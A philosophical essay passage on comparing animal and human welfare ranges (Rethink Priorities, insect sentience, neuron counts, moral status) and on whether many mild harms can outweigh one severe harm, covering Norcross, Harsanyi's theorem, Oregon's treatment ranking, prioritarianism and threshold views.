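Whether a welfare range is symmetric around zero doesn't affect its size, but it does affect how much an improvement in an animal's conditions is worth. Rethink Priorities gives the example of hens that move from cages to a cage-free barn. Suppose human welfare runs from −50 to 50 and a hen's from −5 to 5. If the average caged hen is halfway from zero to her worst possible state and the average barn hen is a quarter of the way, the move raises a hen from −2.5 to −1.25. A year of healthy human life is worth 50 on this scale, so the gain of 1.25 is worth 0.025 of such a year. Now suppose a hen's welfare runs from −9 to 1. Her range is still 10, but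 the same move raises her from −4.5 to −2.25, which is worth 0.045 of a healthy human year, nearly twice as much.

The estimates compare intensities at a given moment, so they don't make one person equal to three chickens, because humans live much longer. An animal with half a human's range and a lifespan of ten years has a sixteenth of the capacity for welfare of a human who lives to 80. But lifespan is irrelevant when the harm lasts an hour.

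### The 2024 book and its critics

The team turned the project into a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024), edited by Fischer. It presents its results as tentative and as a proof of concept. Fischer writes in *New Open Access Book* that the book keeps the project's basic method and its main conclusion, that many farmed animals can probably have pains "that aren't that much less intense" than human ones.

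Several of the estimates changed in the book, which combines only three models. One gives every species the same range and has a weight of 10 per cent, one uses features of the nervous system and has 30 per cent, and one adds up traits and has 60 per cent. The estimate for pigs fell from 0.515 to 0.44, while those for chickens rose from 0.332 to 0.40, black soldier flies from 0.013 to 0.073, and shrimp from 0.031 to 0.27. Part of the rise for shrimp comes from comparing a new mean with an old median, since the old mean was already 0.19. Still, the shrimp estimate changed a lot without any major discovery about shrimp, which is a reason not to rely on it heavily.

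In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, Brobin (2026) objects mainly to the model that adds up traits. The model records whether an animal has a trait but not how much of it, so a shrimp and a bonobo can both score as "social". The total also depends on which traits the researchers thought to list. Brobin expects that clever animals would outscore other animals by more if the list had 5,000 narrow traits instead of 48.

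Fischer agreed with these criticisms in a reply. He described the models as "toy models" that nobody should trust on their own. He also said that grading traits by degree would lower some animals' scores, but filling gaps in the research would raise others, such as those of fish and flies. He thinks the figures make sense only to someone who already believes that animals' feelings are probably similar in intensity to ours, and who wants evidence before accepting any particular difference.

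That reply is a significant concession, because the project's starting point can affect its results. The project starts near equality and moves away from it when the literature gives a reason to. Someone who instead presumes that an animal with a tiny brain has weak feelings until shown otherwise could read the same literature and arrive at much smaller numbers. *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* proposes that panels of experts weight the traits through structured deliberation. This would make the weights less dependent on one team, but the experts would still have to choose where to start.

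### Are insects sentient?

For insects, the larger doubt is whether they feel anything. In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch addresses this doubt by sorting beings into categories instead of giving each a probability of sentience. He calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to identify what might harm the being and what precautions would help. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) reports that Birch's candidates include all adult vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, crabs, lobsters, some shrimps and all adult insects.

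Birch classes insect larvae as "investigation priorities" rather than sentience candidates, because the evidence so far is too limited. He puts spiders, snails, nematode worms and some shrimps in the same category. The distinction between adult insects and larvae matters for insect farming, since farmers mostly harvest black soldier flies as larvae.

To Birch, the most telling behaviour is an animal trading off a harm against something it values. In one experiment, researchers gave hermit crabs electric shocks inside their shells, varying both the voltage and the quality of the shell. The crabs traded one off against the other in deciding whether to leave. If leaving were a simple reflex, only the voltage should matter. Birch argues that a crab can't directly sense the quality of a shell as it senses a shock, so it must somehow represent what it would lose by leaving and weigh that against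 the shock.

However, hermit crabs are crustaceans, and Birch's case for insects also relies on anatomy. All adult insects have a central complex, a structure in the middle of the brain, which he compares with the midbrain mechanisms that some scientists think are enough for sentience in vertebrates. He leaves out larvae because their central complex is not fully developed. He calls this a judgement call and accepts that another panel of experts could easily decide differently.

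Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt both kinds of evidence. A chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against better control of the board, and presumably feels nothing. People constantly adjust their balance as they walk, mostly without noticing. A crab that weighs a shock against a shell might also do so without being aware of it, or might not represent either one. Having a particular brain region might not be enough for consciousness either, because several leading theories tie consciousness to how parts of the brain are connected. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also ask why Birch dismisses claims about sentience in plants and bacteria as speculative but takes theories based on the midbrain seriously.

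These objections weaken the evidence without removing it. Some weighing happens unconsciously, but if sentient animals weigh harms more often or more flexibly than non-sentient ones would, seeing an animal do it should still make it somewhat more likely that the animal is sentient. Duffy describes a way to include this in the calculation. For each species, the team compared the number of relevant traits with the number that humans sometimes display unconsciously. People can learn by simple association without being aware of it, so the same kind of learning in a fly shouldn't count for much. Navigating an unfamiliar route would count for more if there were less evidence that humans can do it unconsciously.

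The comparison lowered the mean probability for black soldier flies from 0.46 to 0.29 but raised the one for bees only from 0.45 to 0.47. Both results depend heavily on the starting figures, which came from three researchers' judgements in 2019, with fruit flies standing in for black soldier flies. The team also reduced the effect of the new evidence by an amount that Duffy calls somewhat arbitrary. The probabilities for insects are therefore closer to informed guesses than to measurements. Rethink Priorities makes the more modest claim that there is no good argument for putting the probability below 1 per cent for any of the invertebrates it studied. This seems right, given how little anyone knows about what makes a brain conscious.

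### Counting neurons

The obvious alternative to estimating welfare ranges from a long list of traits is to use brain size. A chicken has about 0.24 per cent as many neurons as a human, and a black soldier fly about 0.0004 per cent. If a welfare range is proportional to the number of neurons, the chicken's median estimate of 0.332 is well over a hundred times too high, and the fly's is over 3,000 times too high.

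No one has shown that animals with more neurons feel more intensely. The argument for counting neurons is that more of them can do more processing, so a pain that alters millions of times as much activity might be much greater. But Brobin notes that many neurons have nothing to do with feeling, and neurons also differ in size, firing rate and number of connections. An animal with a larger brain might even need less pain, because a clever animal can learn to avoid danger without such a strong signal.

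A compromise is to let the range rise less than proportionally with the number of neurons. The formula divides the animal's neuron count by a human's and raises the result to some power. A power of 0 gives all animals the same range, and a power of 1 makes the range proportional to the neuron count. Vasco Grilo, who writes about the cost-effectiveness of helping animals, observed in the discussion of Brobin's critique that a power of 0.188 matches the estimates in the 2024 book fairly well.

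| Power | Chicken | Black soldier fly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.188 | 0.32 | 0.097 |
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.0024 | 0.000004 |

Nobody has independent evidence for any of these powers, and the choice between them changes the fly's value by a factor of 250,000.

Someone who is unsure whether neurons matter can't simply average the answers either, because the result depends on which animal's range is fixed at 1. Suppose a chicken's range is equally likely to be a third or a four-hundredth of a human's. If the human's range is fixed at 1, the chicken's averages about 0.17, or a sixth of the human's. If the chicken's range is fixed at 1, the human's averages about 200, which makes the chicken's a two-hundredth of the human's. The two results differ by a factor of more than 30, even though they use the same beliefs. Averaging always gives a higher relative value to the animal whose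 range is not fixed, which is a version of the two envelopes problem in decision theory.

Rethink Priorities fixes the value of human pain at 1 under every theory. There is a fair case for this, because human pain is the only kind whose intensity any of us knows first-hand, and we know it whichever theory is true. A critic can answer that if neurons matter, human pain is enormous compared with a fly's, and fixing it at 1 hides how much is at stake for humans on that theory. The geometric mean of the two ratios, a third and a four-hundredth, is about a thirty-fifth whether the human or the animal is the reference point. But it is not an expected value, and it falls to zero if any theory gives the animal a range of zero. The human reference point seems the most defensible of the three options, although if neuron counts do matter, the published averages lean towards small animals.

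### Can equal pain count for less?

Suppose a chicken and a person feel equally intense pain for the same length of time. The project's second assumption implies that their pains matter equally. Shelly Kagan, a moral philosopher at Yale, denies this. He thinks beings with more sophisticated minds have higher moral status, and that a harm to a being of higher status counts for more than an equal harm to one of lower status.

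One of his arguments, about fairness, starts from the common belief that helping those who are worse off is especially important. Even a contented mouse has a much less rich life than most people do, so if mice had the same status as humans, we would have to help mice before almost anyone else. Kagan finds this absurd and concludes that a mouse has a weaker claim to a good life. The standard objection is that if status depends on mental capacities, the suffering of humans with severe cognitive disabilities should count for less too, since their capacities may be no greater than some animals'. Kagan replies that these people could have had the capacities of ordinary adults, which raises their status above a mouse's. But it isn't clear why a capacity that someone could have had should make their pain matter more.

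The fairness argument also seems more persuasive about good lives than about pain. Someone can believe that a mouse is not owed a life as rich as a human's and still think that its agony is as bad as equal agony in anyone else. *The Speciesism Debate* draws on another of Kagan's points, that the principle of equal weight applies only to interests that really are alike. Many human and animal interests may differ in kind, and giving those interests unequal weight need not be prejudice. But if two beings share any interest, it is surely the interest in not being in pain. Rethink Priorities regards differences in status as very hard to defend.

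Anyone who accepts differences in moral status has to keep status separate from welfare range. If a chicken's simpler mind is the reason both for giving it a third of a human's welfare range and for giving its pain a tenth of the weight, its pain counts a thirtieth as much as a human's. That is consistent only if a simpler mind both reduces how much the chicken feels and makes what it feels less important. It would be a mistake to apply both discounts because of one vague sense that chickens matter less.

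### From a chicken's hours to human hours

Multiplying Welfare Footprint's 54 hours of Disabling pain from lameness by the chicken's median welfare range of 0.332 gives 18 human-equivalent hours. Using the 5th and 95th percentile estimates of the welfare range instead gives about six minutes and 47 hours. Someone who followed Kagan and gave chickens a tenth of human status would reduce the 18 hours to 1.8.

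The conversion assumes that Disabling pain takes up the same share of a chicken's range as of a human's. This is a natural reading, because the category's definition refers to the animal's own attention and behaviour. But a reader of the project's estimates argued that pain which takes over nearly all of an animal's attention may be about equally intense in any species. If so, the conversion should adjust only for the probability of sentience, and 54 hours in a chicken would be equivalent to about 47 in a human.

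The 0.332 figure for chickens already includes the probability of sentience, so multiplying the 18 hours by that probability, 0.88, would count the same doubt twice. For chickens this only reduces the answer to about 16 hours, but the same mistake makes the harm to black soldier flies look less than a third as bad as it should, and the harm to silkworms about a twelfth as bad. Leaving the probability out when it is needed is just as easy. Rethink Priorities's statements about factors of 10 and 100 assume that the animals are sentient, so anyone who uses them has to multiply by the probability once.

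Suppose the minor pains in the headache case belong to animals, and each takes up the same share of the animal's range as a mild headache does of a human's. At the ratio of 1,000, where 6,000 human headaches were as bad as the hour of agony, the 2023 medians imply that matching that hour would take about 18,000 chickens or 460,000 black soldier flies. Counting the flies' probability of sentience twice would raise their number to about 1.6 million.

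## Adding every harm to one total

The simplest rule for combining harms is to add them all up. The badness of one being's harm is its intensity multiplied by its duration, and the badness of an outcome is the sum for every being affected:

total badness = (intensity × duration for the first being) + (intensity × duration for the second) + …

If N beings suffer the same harm, the total harm is N × intensity × duration. This rule requires a scale on which one harm can meaningfully be called twice as intense as another, with the same unit for everyone.

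In the headache case, if a minute of agony is 1,000 times as bad as a minute of headache, 6,000 headaches are as bad in total as the one person's agony. With one more headache, the headaches are worse, and anyone who thinks that we should always prevent the worse outcome must then cure them and leave the one person in agony. A different ratio changes the break-even number, but any finite ratio has one.

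Health economists use a rule of this kind. They weight each year of life by the quality of health in that year, then add up the resulting quality-adjusted life years across patients. In *Partial Aggregation*, Kneer and Viehoff describe such cost-benefit analysis as by far the most common systematic way for health policymakers to choose between helping a few people a lot and helping many people a little.

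Many people find the verdict on the headaches appalling. Bentham's Bulldog replies that nobody has reliable intuitions about large numbers, since people will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. That is a good reason to distrust a gut reaction to 3^^^3 dust specks, but it can't fully explain the reaction to the headaches. We can picture 6,001 people, who would fit into a small football ground, and most of us would still hesitate to leave somebody in agony to cure their headaches.

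### Deaths for the sake of convenience

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends a harsher version of the verdict, which he calls "life for headaches". On this view, it would be permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent a large enough finite number of mild headaches.

Norcross points out that a consequentialist can't avoid this by saying that a death and a mass of headaches are incomparable, meaning that neither is worse and they are not equally bad. If an act is permissible only when it is at least as good as every alternative, then killing the person and letting the headaches continue are both wrong. If an act is permissible whenever no alternative is better, then both are permissible. To forbid only the killing, a consequentialist has to say that one death is worse than any number of headaches.

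Norcross argues that most people already reject that claim in practice. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives a year, by preventing accidents and reducing pollution from fuel. The main drawback would be slower journeys. Yet few people think the government is obliged to impose such a limit. Those who do face the same question about a limit of 40 miles per hour, then 30, and finally about abolishing private cars.

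He then looks for a morally important difference between the two cases and rejects eight candidates. One is that nobody can say which road deaths a lower speed limit would have prevented. Against this, Norcross imagines two prisoners about to be gassed. A computer is going to spare one at random, but an official unplugs it a minute early and both die. There is no fact about which prisoner would have lived, but what the official did is as bad as killing one person.

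Another suggestion is that road users chose the system, or at least benefit from it and accept its risks. But only about 39 per cent of eligible voters took part in the 1994 congressional elections, children can't vote at all, and exhaust fumes also kill people who never go near a car. It also doesn't seem to matter that high speed limits only let people die. In another of Norcross's cases, Fred is rushing to catch a train with the only cure for an outbreak of headaches when he passes a drowning baby. He wouldn't kill anyone by hurrying on, but leaving the baby to drown seems just as bad as killing someone to cure the headaches.

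These replies are good, but Norcross deals with most of the differences separately. A typical road user runs a small risk, gains from the speed that causes it, and is not singled out beforehand. He doesn't consider this combination, which seems to be the most important one. The prisoners gain nothing when the official unplugs the computer, and the baby gains nothing when other people's headaches are cured. A higher speed limit could be a good bet for a typical driver, and if so, we could defend it to her without weighing her death against anyone else's convenience. Fast roads also provide more than convenience, because they get people to work and to hospital.

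Still, the actual policy is a bad bet for some people, such as a child who lives beside a motorway and never travels on it. Most of us accept the policy anyway, so the comparison keeps some of its force. But much of the comparison's appeal comes from the idea that a tiny risk of something terrible can be worth taking for a small benefit, and Norcross later made a separate argument from that idea.

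### A tiny chance of agony or a certain headache

In *Great Harms from small benefits grow* (1998), Norcross imagines a billion people who are about to have a moderately severe headache for a day. Agnes, a young woman in a remote village, will die of a fever unless a passing traveller gives her antibiotics. The headaches will be prevented only if she dies. Most people would save Agnes. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, sets out Norcross's argument that her death would nevertheless be the better outcome:

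1. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying. On average those risks would kill five people, and the chance that nobody would die is less than 1 per cent.
2. It is better for five million people each to run that risk than for each of them to have a headache for a day. Any one of them could reasonably drive to a pharmacy for a painkiller, even though driving carries a small risk of death.
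3. So it is better for one person to die than for five million people to have a headache for a day.

The conclusion follows if "better than" is transitive. A billion headaches are worse still.

The same reasoning works for the headache case. Suppose N + 1 people will draw lots to decide which one of them faces the hour of agony, and the other N will each face a headache. Before the draw, the bystander must announce which side he will help. If he promises to prevent the agony, each person has N chances in N + 1 of a headache. If he promises to prevent the headaches, each has one chance in N + 1 of agony. The table is based on the assumptions that the agony is 6,000 times as bad as a headache and that people weigh outcomes in proportion to their probability.

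| N | Chance of a headache if he prevents the agony | Chance of agony if he prevents the headaches | How bad that chance of agony is, in headaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 in 101 | 1 in 101 | 59 |
| 6,000 | 6,000 in 6,001 | 1 in 6,001 | Just under 1 |
| 1,000,000 | Almost certain | 1 in 1,000,001 | 0.006 |

When N is 100, everyone should want him to prevent the agony. When N is a million, everyone should want him to prevent the headaches, because the risk of agony is only about a 167th as bad as an almost certain headache. The two promises are equally good when N is 6,000. This matches the additive rule's break-even number, even though each person has only compared two risks to herself and nobody has added up harms to different people.

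The argument depends on judging the promises *ex ante*, by each individual's prospects before the draw. We could instead judge them *ex post*, by the harms people end up with in each possible outcome. Whatever the outcome of the draw, one person will be in agony while everyone else has at most a headache at stake. In *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, Kowalczyk (2024) explains that each approach relies on an attractive principle. Ex ante Pareto rules out an option if another gives everyone affected better prospects. Statewise dominance requires that if we should choose an option whatever the outcome, we should choose it before we know the outcome. Someone who would always help the person in agony after the draw can't satisfy both principles when N is a million.

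One way to resist the argument is to deny that any risk of agony is worth taking to avoid a headache. *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks* (2026), a follow-up by Bentham's Bulldog, reports that Ibrahim Dagher takes roughly this line. Dagher would rather have a slightly worse dust speck for certain than face an almost unimaginably small chance of being tortured. Kowalczyk agrees that the argument depends on people tolerating some risk, and finds this assumption plausible but not compelling.

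But the opposite assumption is very hard to live by. Bentham's Bulldog points out that if any chance of torture outweighed every mild pain and pleasure, it would be wrong to eat an ice cream that raised the chance by one in a googolplex. Dagher could reply that nobody can tell which acts raise the risk, but people knowingly run such risks when they cross a road to buy aspirin.

A more natural response is that we may ignore a tiny risk to one person but not the same risk to a great many people. Dougherty tests this with a poisoning victim who will have a headache and then die unless a rescuer brings her one of two antidotes. The first is certain to save her life but won't cure the headache. The second has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing, but otherwise it will save her life and cure the headache. It seems permissible to bring her the second antidote.

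Suppose a new victim arrives every day. If the rescuer may take the risk for one victim, it seems he may take it for each. But after ten billion victims, the chance that at least one has died is over 99.99 per cent. The rescuer has almost certainly cured a vast number of headaches and caused a few deaths. If he may make that result almost certain, it is hard to see why he may not bring it about directly.

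Dougherty's argument doesn't rely on the transitivity of "better than", or even on the idea that outcomes can be better or worse. So people who reject consequentialism can't dismiss it as easily as Norcross's version. Dougherty doesn't say which belief we should give up. He quotes Parfit, who holds that we shouldn't ignore a small chance when it "will be taken a very large number of times". But if the rescuer switches to the reliable antidote after the first million victims, the next victim gets a headache because of how many strangers came before her. Her prospects are the same as the first victim's, so she could fairly complain about being treated differently.

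In the philosopher Michael Huemer's version, which Bentham's Bulldog retells, the gambles take place in separate galaxies instead of on successive days. If taking the tiny risk is better in each galaxy, and what happens in one doesn't affect the others, then taking it in all of them is better.

In the original headache case, though, nobody draws lots, and the bystander can see who is in agony. Preventing the headaches was never a good bet for the person in agony. To extend the argument to her, we have to assume that an outcome is equally bad no matter who suffers in it or how they came to suffer. This assumption is reasonable for judging how bad an outcome is, but more doubtful for deciding whom to help, because the person in agony can object that she never agreed to a gamble and never had a chance of winning one. So the argument supports the claim that a million headaches are worse than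 her agony more strongly than it supports the claim that the bystander ought to prevent the headaches.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi had already turned a similar idea into a mathematical proof in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His social aggregation theorem has three premises, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state in terms of what is good for people:

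1. How good a prospect is for each individual follows expected utility theory.
2. How good a prospect is overall also follows expected utility theory.
3. If a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is ex ante Pareto, stated in terms of which prospect is better.

In expected utility theory, each outcome gets a number, and the value of a gamble is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. The theory rests on four axioms. Completeness requires that any two gambles can be ranked. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Independence requires that adding the same chance of some third gamble to both options doesn't change which is better. Continuity requires that, however bad an outcome is,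 a small enough chance of it is worth taking for a modest gain.

From these premises Harsanyi proved that one prospect is better than another exactly when the sum of everyone's utilities is higher. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with two people dividing fruit, but its main step also works with headaches. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Anna and Ben get headaches. In the first gamble, heads gives them both a headache and tails gives neither of them one. In the second, heads gives only Anna a headache and tails gives only Ben one.

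Anna has a 50 per cent chance of a headache in both gambles, and so does Ben. The gambles are therefore equally good for each of them, and by the third premise they are equally good overall. By the second premise, the badness of each gamble is the average badness of its two outcomes. This gives:

½ × badness(both) + ½ × badness(neither) = ½ × badness(only Anna) + ½ × badness(only Ben)

If we count neither person having a headache as zero and double both sides, the badness of both headaches equals the badness of Anna's plus the badness of Ben's. If one person's headache is as bad as another's, two headaches are exactly twice as bad as one. We can add a third person in the same way, then a fourth, and so on up to N.

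Continuity implies that some chance of agony is exactly as bad for a person as a guaranteed headache, so agony is always a finite number of times worse than a headache. If it is 6,000 times worse, it takes 6,001 headaches to outweigh it. Someone who believes that agony lies above a lexical threshold has to reject continuity. The theorem shows that if they keep the other premises, they have to refuse to take even the smallest risk of agony to avoid a headache, though this doesn't refute their view.

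Most people who resist Harsanyi's conclusion on moral grounds reject ex ante Pareto. In the first gamble, Anna and Ben always end up equal, but in the second, one of them always suffers alone. Someone who dislikes inequality may think the second gamble is worse, even though both gambles give each person the same prospects.

Critics also argue that ex ante Pareto gives too much weight to preferences that depend on ignorance. When a million people prefer a small risk of agony to a headache, they agree only because they don't know who will lose. The bystander doesn't know either, but he does know that someone will lose, and that she would vote against the policy if she could see her future. However, a bystander who rejects the policy for this reason has to choose one that everyone affected would reject on the information they all have, which is uncomfortable if his aim is to respect individuals.

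Other critics reject independence. Suppose one dose of medicine could cure either Anna or Ben, and curing either would be equally good. Expected utility theory then implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the dose to Anna. Many people think tossing a coin is fairer and therefore better. A defender of the theory could reply that unfair treatment is part of the outcome and makes it worse. But this reply weakens ex ante Pareto, unless the unfairness is also bad for the person who suffers it.

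Pivato and Tchouante (2024) note that Harsanyi's framework assumes known, objective probabilities for every risk, which limits how often it applies. This limitation matters less for the headache case, because we can stipulate the odds.

The utilities in the theorem describe how good each prospect is for a person, including how much risk it makes sense for her to take. They may not be amounts of welfare, so Amartya Sen objected that the theorem doesn't by itself establish utilitarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree, since adding utilities gives the same ranking as adding welfare only if the two rise in proportion. Sen's objection affects how much weight each harm should get, but not whether the weighted harms add up, so it doesn't help someone who thinks no number of headaches could outweigh the agony.

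### Nobody feels the total

The best-known objection to adding harms is that it ignores the separateness of persons. A person may sensibly accept a headache today to avoid a worse one tomorrow, because she gets the benefit herself. If we leave someone in agony to cure other people's headaches, their relief doesn't compensate her. Taurek made the related complaint that separate people's headaches don't add up to a severe pain for anyone.

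Defenders of adding reply that the total measures how bad the outcome is, not what anyone experiences. An epidemic that kills ten thousand people is worse than one that kills a single person, even though each victim dies only once. Harsanyi's proof strengthens this reply because it starts from what is good for Anna and Ben separately, without treating them as one person. The addition comes from how their separate prospects combine.

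A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's original post tried to revive the objection with an analogy from physics. A trillion low-frequency radio waves can't knock an electron loose as a single gamma ray can, so perhaps a trillion mild discomforts can't amount to one moment of agony, even for an observer who felt them all. This is right if intensity is what matters, since no number of headaches makes anyone's pain as intense as agony. But enough radio waves do carry more energy than a gamma ray. The analogy doesn't settle whether the badness of an outcome adds up like energy or, like the power to knock an electron loose, does not. The additive rule assumes that badness adds up, and the examples of epidemics and ordinary headaches suggest that this is at least often true.

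So the objection doesn't show that the total is meaningless or fails to measure badness. But the point about compensation still holds, because it is about what we can justify to the person in agony. Parfit allowed that this person may have the stronger claim to be helped.

### Oregon's ranking of medical treatments

In the US state of Oregon, a commission used the additive rule to rank medical treatments, then withdrew the ranking. In 1989 the state decided to offer public health insurance to more poor people and pay for it by covering fewer treatments. It set up a Health Services Commission to decide which treatments mattered most. In May 1990 the commission produced a draft list of more than 1,600 condition-treatment pairs.

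The commission ranked the pairs mainly by cost per unit of benefit, from lowest to highest. Doctors estimated what would happen to patients with and without each treatment, and a telephone survey of Oregonians provided weights for different symptoms and disabilities. The commission multiplied the improvement in quality of life by the number of years it would last, then divided the cost of the treatment by the result.

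The physician David Hadorn published some of the results in 1991. Capping a tooth cost about $38 and improved a patient's quality of life by 0.08 for 4 years, which equals 0.32 of a healthy year. Surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb and can kill the woman, cost about $4,015 and improved quality of life by 0.71 for 48 years, or about 34 healthy years. Both treatments cost just under $120 per healthy year, and the tooth cap ranked one place higher on the list. Splints for a painful jaw also ranked just above surgery for appendicitis.

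One operation cost about as much as 105 tooth caps. The formula therefore treated slightly better teeth for 105 people as roughly equal to saving one woman's life. Many people found this absurd, and the commission withdrew the list.

In 1991 Oregon's commissioners published a new list of about 700 condition-treatment pairs in 17 categories. They ranked the categories by their own judgement and by what they had heard at public meetings, and put treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery at the top. Within each category they ordered treatments mainly by benefit, then moved some by hand where the result still looked wrong. The federal government rejected the plan in 1992 because it thought the quality-of-life ratings could discriminate against disabled people. Oregon changed the method again, and the programme began in 1994.

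Addition was only part of what went wrong. Many of the costs and outcomes were rough estimates, and the tooth cap result depended heavily on the 0.08 figure. If the true improvement had been 0.04, each healthy year from a cap would have cost twice as much, and the surgery would have ranked well above it. Both treatments were also in the top quarter of the list, so Oregon might well have paid for both. But better data could only have changed how cheap a minor treatment had to be to outrank life-saving surgery. Under the same formula, any treatment with a real benefit would still do so if it were cheap enough.

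### Extra weight for the worse off

Someone who dislikes this result may want to keep adding harms but give more weight to people who are worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Suppose one outcome gives two people 5 units of welfare each, and another gives one of them 10 and the other 0. Both outcomes total 10. If we take the square root of each person's welfare before adding, the equal outcome scores about 4.5 and the unequal one about 3.2. The square root rises more slowly as welfare increases, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone with less.

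Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that, under Harsanyi's premises, giving priority to the worse off goes together with caution about risks to oneself. If the square root of a person's welfare is the right measure of how good it is for her, she should prefer 5 units for certain to a coin toss between 10 and nothing. A cautious person will also accept only a smaller risk of agony to avoid a headache, and this raises the break-even number.

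The simplest way to apply priority to the headache case is to multiply the badness of the agony by a weight, *w*. The headaches are then worse once N exceeds 6,000*w*. A weight of 10 raises the break-even number to 60,000, and a weight of a million raises it to six billion.

A curve can give a similar result without a separate weight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention the formula 1 − *e*^(−welfare), which also works for negative welfare. Suppose an ordinary pain-free state is 0, a headache is −0.001 and agony is −6, so that the agony is still 6,000 times as bad before we add any priority. The formula makes it about 402,000 times as bad. Doubling the exponent bends the curve more sharply and raises the figure to about 81 million. No experiment shows which curve to use, and the choice affects the result more than most disagreements about measuring pain do.

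Priority can also conflict with what everyone wants beforehand. Suppose the weight is 10 and 10,001 people draw lots, with one facing agony and 10,000 facing headaches. If each person simply weighs harms by their probability, the risk of agony is only about 0.6 times as bad as a headache, so everyone wants the bystander to prevent the headaches. But the weighted total is 60,000 for the agony and 10,000 for the headaches, so the prioritarian prevents the agony. A prioritarian who applies the weights to outcomes in this way must give up ex ante Pareto, and with it Harsanyi's argument for adding.

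The meaning of "worse off" also matters. If it refers to someone's whole life, a person who has been happy for decades could spend an hour in agony and still be better off than a person who has been ill since childhood and now has a headache. Giving priority to the worse off could then even favour the people with headaches. This priority most reliably helps the person in agony if the weight depends on how badly off someone is at the time.

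Any finite weight on the agony only raises the break-even number. If the headaches are worse than the agony at N = 6,001 without the weight, they are worse at some larger N with it. Only an infinite weight would protect the one person at every N, and then even a second of agony would count for more than every headache anyone has ever had.

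## Denying that mild pains can ever equal agony

The spectrum argument also concludes that enough headaches are worse than an hour of agony, but it proceeds in small steps rather than by adding up harms. It starts with one person in agony for an hour. It would seem worse if ten people instead each had a pain 1 per cent milder, because each of them would suffer almost as much as the one. The next step is a hundred people with a pain 1 per cent milder again, then a thousand, and so on down to headaches.

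If a minute of agony is 1,000 times as bad as a minute of headache, it takes 688 steps to reach the level of a headache. By then 10^688 people are each in mild pain for an hour. Another 179 steps, each making the pain 1 per cent shorter, reduce the hour to ten minutes, so the chain ends with 10^867 ordinary headaches.

The argument has three premises:

1. Each step makes things worse.
2. "Worse than" is transitive.
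3. A finite number of steps leads from the agony to the headaches.

One well-known version of the argument left out the third premise, which sounds trivial. It assumed only that, for every bad thing, enough of some lesser bad thing would outweigh it. Schönherr (2017), in *Still Lives for Headaches*, reports the philosopher John Broome's objection that such a chain might never reach a headache. If the first step removed a quarter of the agony, the next an eighth, the next a sixteenth and so on, the pain would never fall below half its original level. Reducing the pain by a fixed percentage at each step avoids this problem.

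Multiplying the sufferers by ten at each step is far more than the additive rule requires. On that rule, 6,001 headaches would already be worse than the agony. The spectrum argument shows only that some number of headaches would be worse, but it assumes much less than the additive rule and doesn't even need a numerical scale of pain. *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks* describes a series of cases in which people are crushed under a heavy weight for ten minutes, with each step making the weight a ten-thousandth of a gram lighter. The argument requires only that, for each weight, some number of people under the slightly lighter one would be worse.

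Anyone who thinks that no number of headaches can be as bad as the agony therefore has to reject one of the first two premises.

### A sharp threshold

A lexical threshold is most appealing within a single life. *Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2015) recounts Parfit's comparison between a century of ecstasy and an eternal life that is always barely worth living, whose only good things are muzak and potatoes. Parfit thought the century would be better for him. Similarly, many people would rather have any number of mild headaches than an hour of the worst agony.

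But the chain has to cross the threshold somewhere, and its neighbouring pains are nearly equal. A strict threshold view therefore implies that one person suffering a pain just above the threshold is worse than 10^867 people suffering a pain 1 per cent milder. Even if the steps were a millionth of a per cent, the view would imply the same about some pair of neighbouring pains.

Dorsey (2009), in *Headaches, Lives and Value*, holds that a harm that thwarts a life project, one of the major plans or relationships that shape a person's life, is worse than any number of harms that don't. This explains why a death might outweigh any number of headaches. But an hour of agony with no lasting effects need not thwart any life project, so Dorsey's view may still allow enough headaches to outweigh it.

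Schönherr tests Dorsey's line with a case in which Bob has set his heart on playing the trombone. Ann can either give Bob headaches triggered by trombone noise, so that he takes up the flute, his second choice, or give everyone headaches that stop just short of interfering with their life plans. Dorsey's line implies that Bob's disappointment is worse, which is very hard to believe. Moving the line doesn't help much. If only the loss of all one's projects counts, then billions of people each losing all but one project cannot outweigh one person losing all of them.

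A threshold based on suffering itself fits the headache case better. One reader of Bentham's Bulldog suggested setting it where pain becomes unbearable, so that the sufferer would do anything to make it stop. *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks* replies that this point could depend on something as trivial as the colour of the light in the room. Changing the light bulb could then be worse than causing almost unbearable pain to any number of other people. The reader could answer that if the new bulb makes the pain unbearable, it has made the suffering itself worse. That seems fair, but the increase may still be tiny, and on this view it would outweigh any amount of pain below the threshold.

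Another reader pointed out that pain could change sharply, just as water that is slowly heated eventually boils away. If the brain jumped from a bearable state straight to agony, with no possible experience in between, the chain would be missing a link, and a threshold there would not be arbitrary. Laboratory experiments can't rule this out, because they stop well short of agony. A third reader argued for such a jump because a dust speck activates touch fibres, while torture activates pain fibres. But headaches also involve pain fibres, so this argument supports a gap between specks and headaches better than one between headaches and agony.

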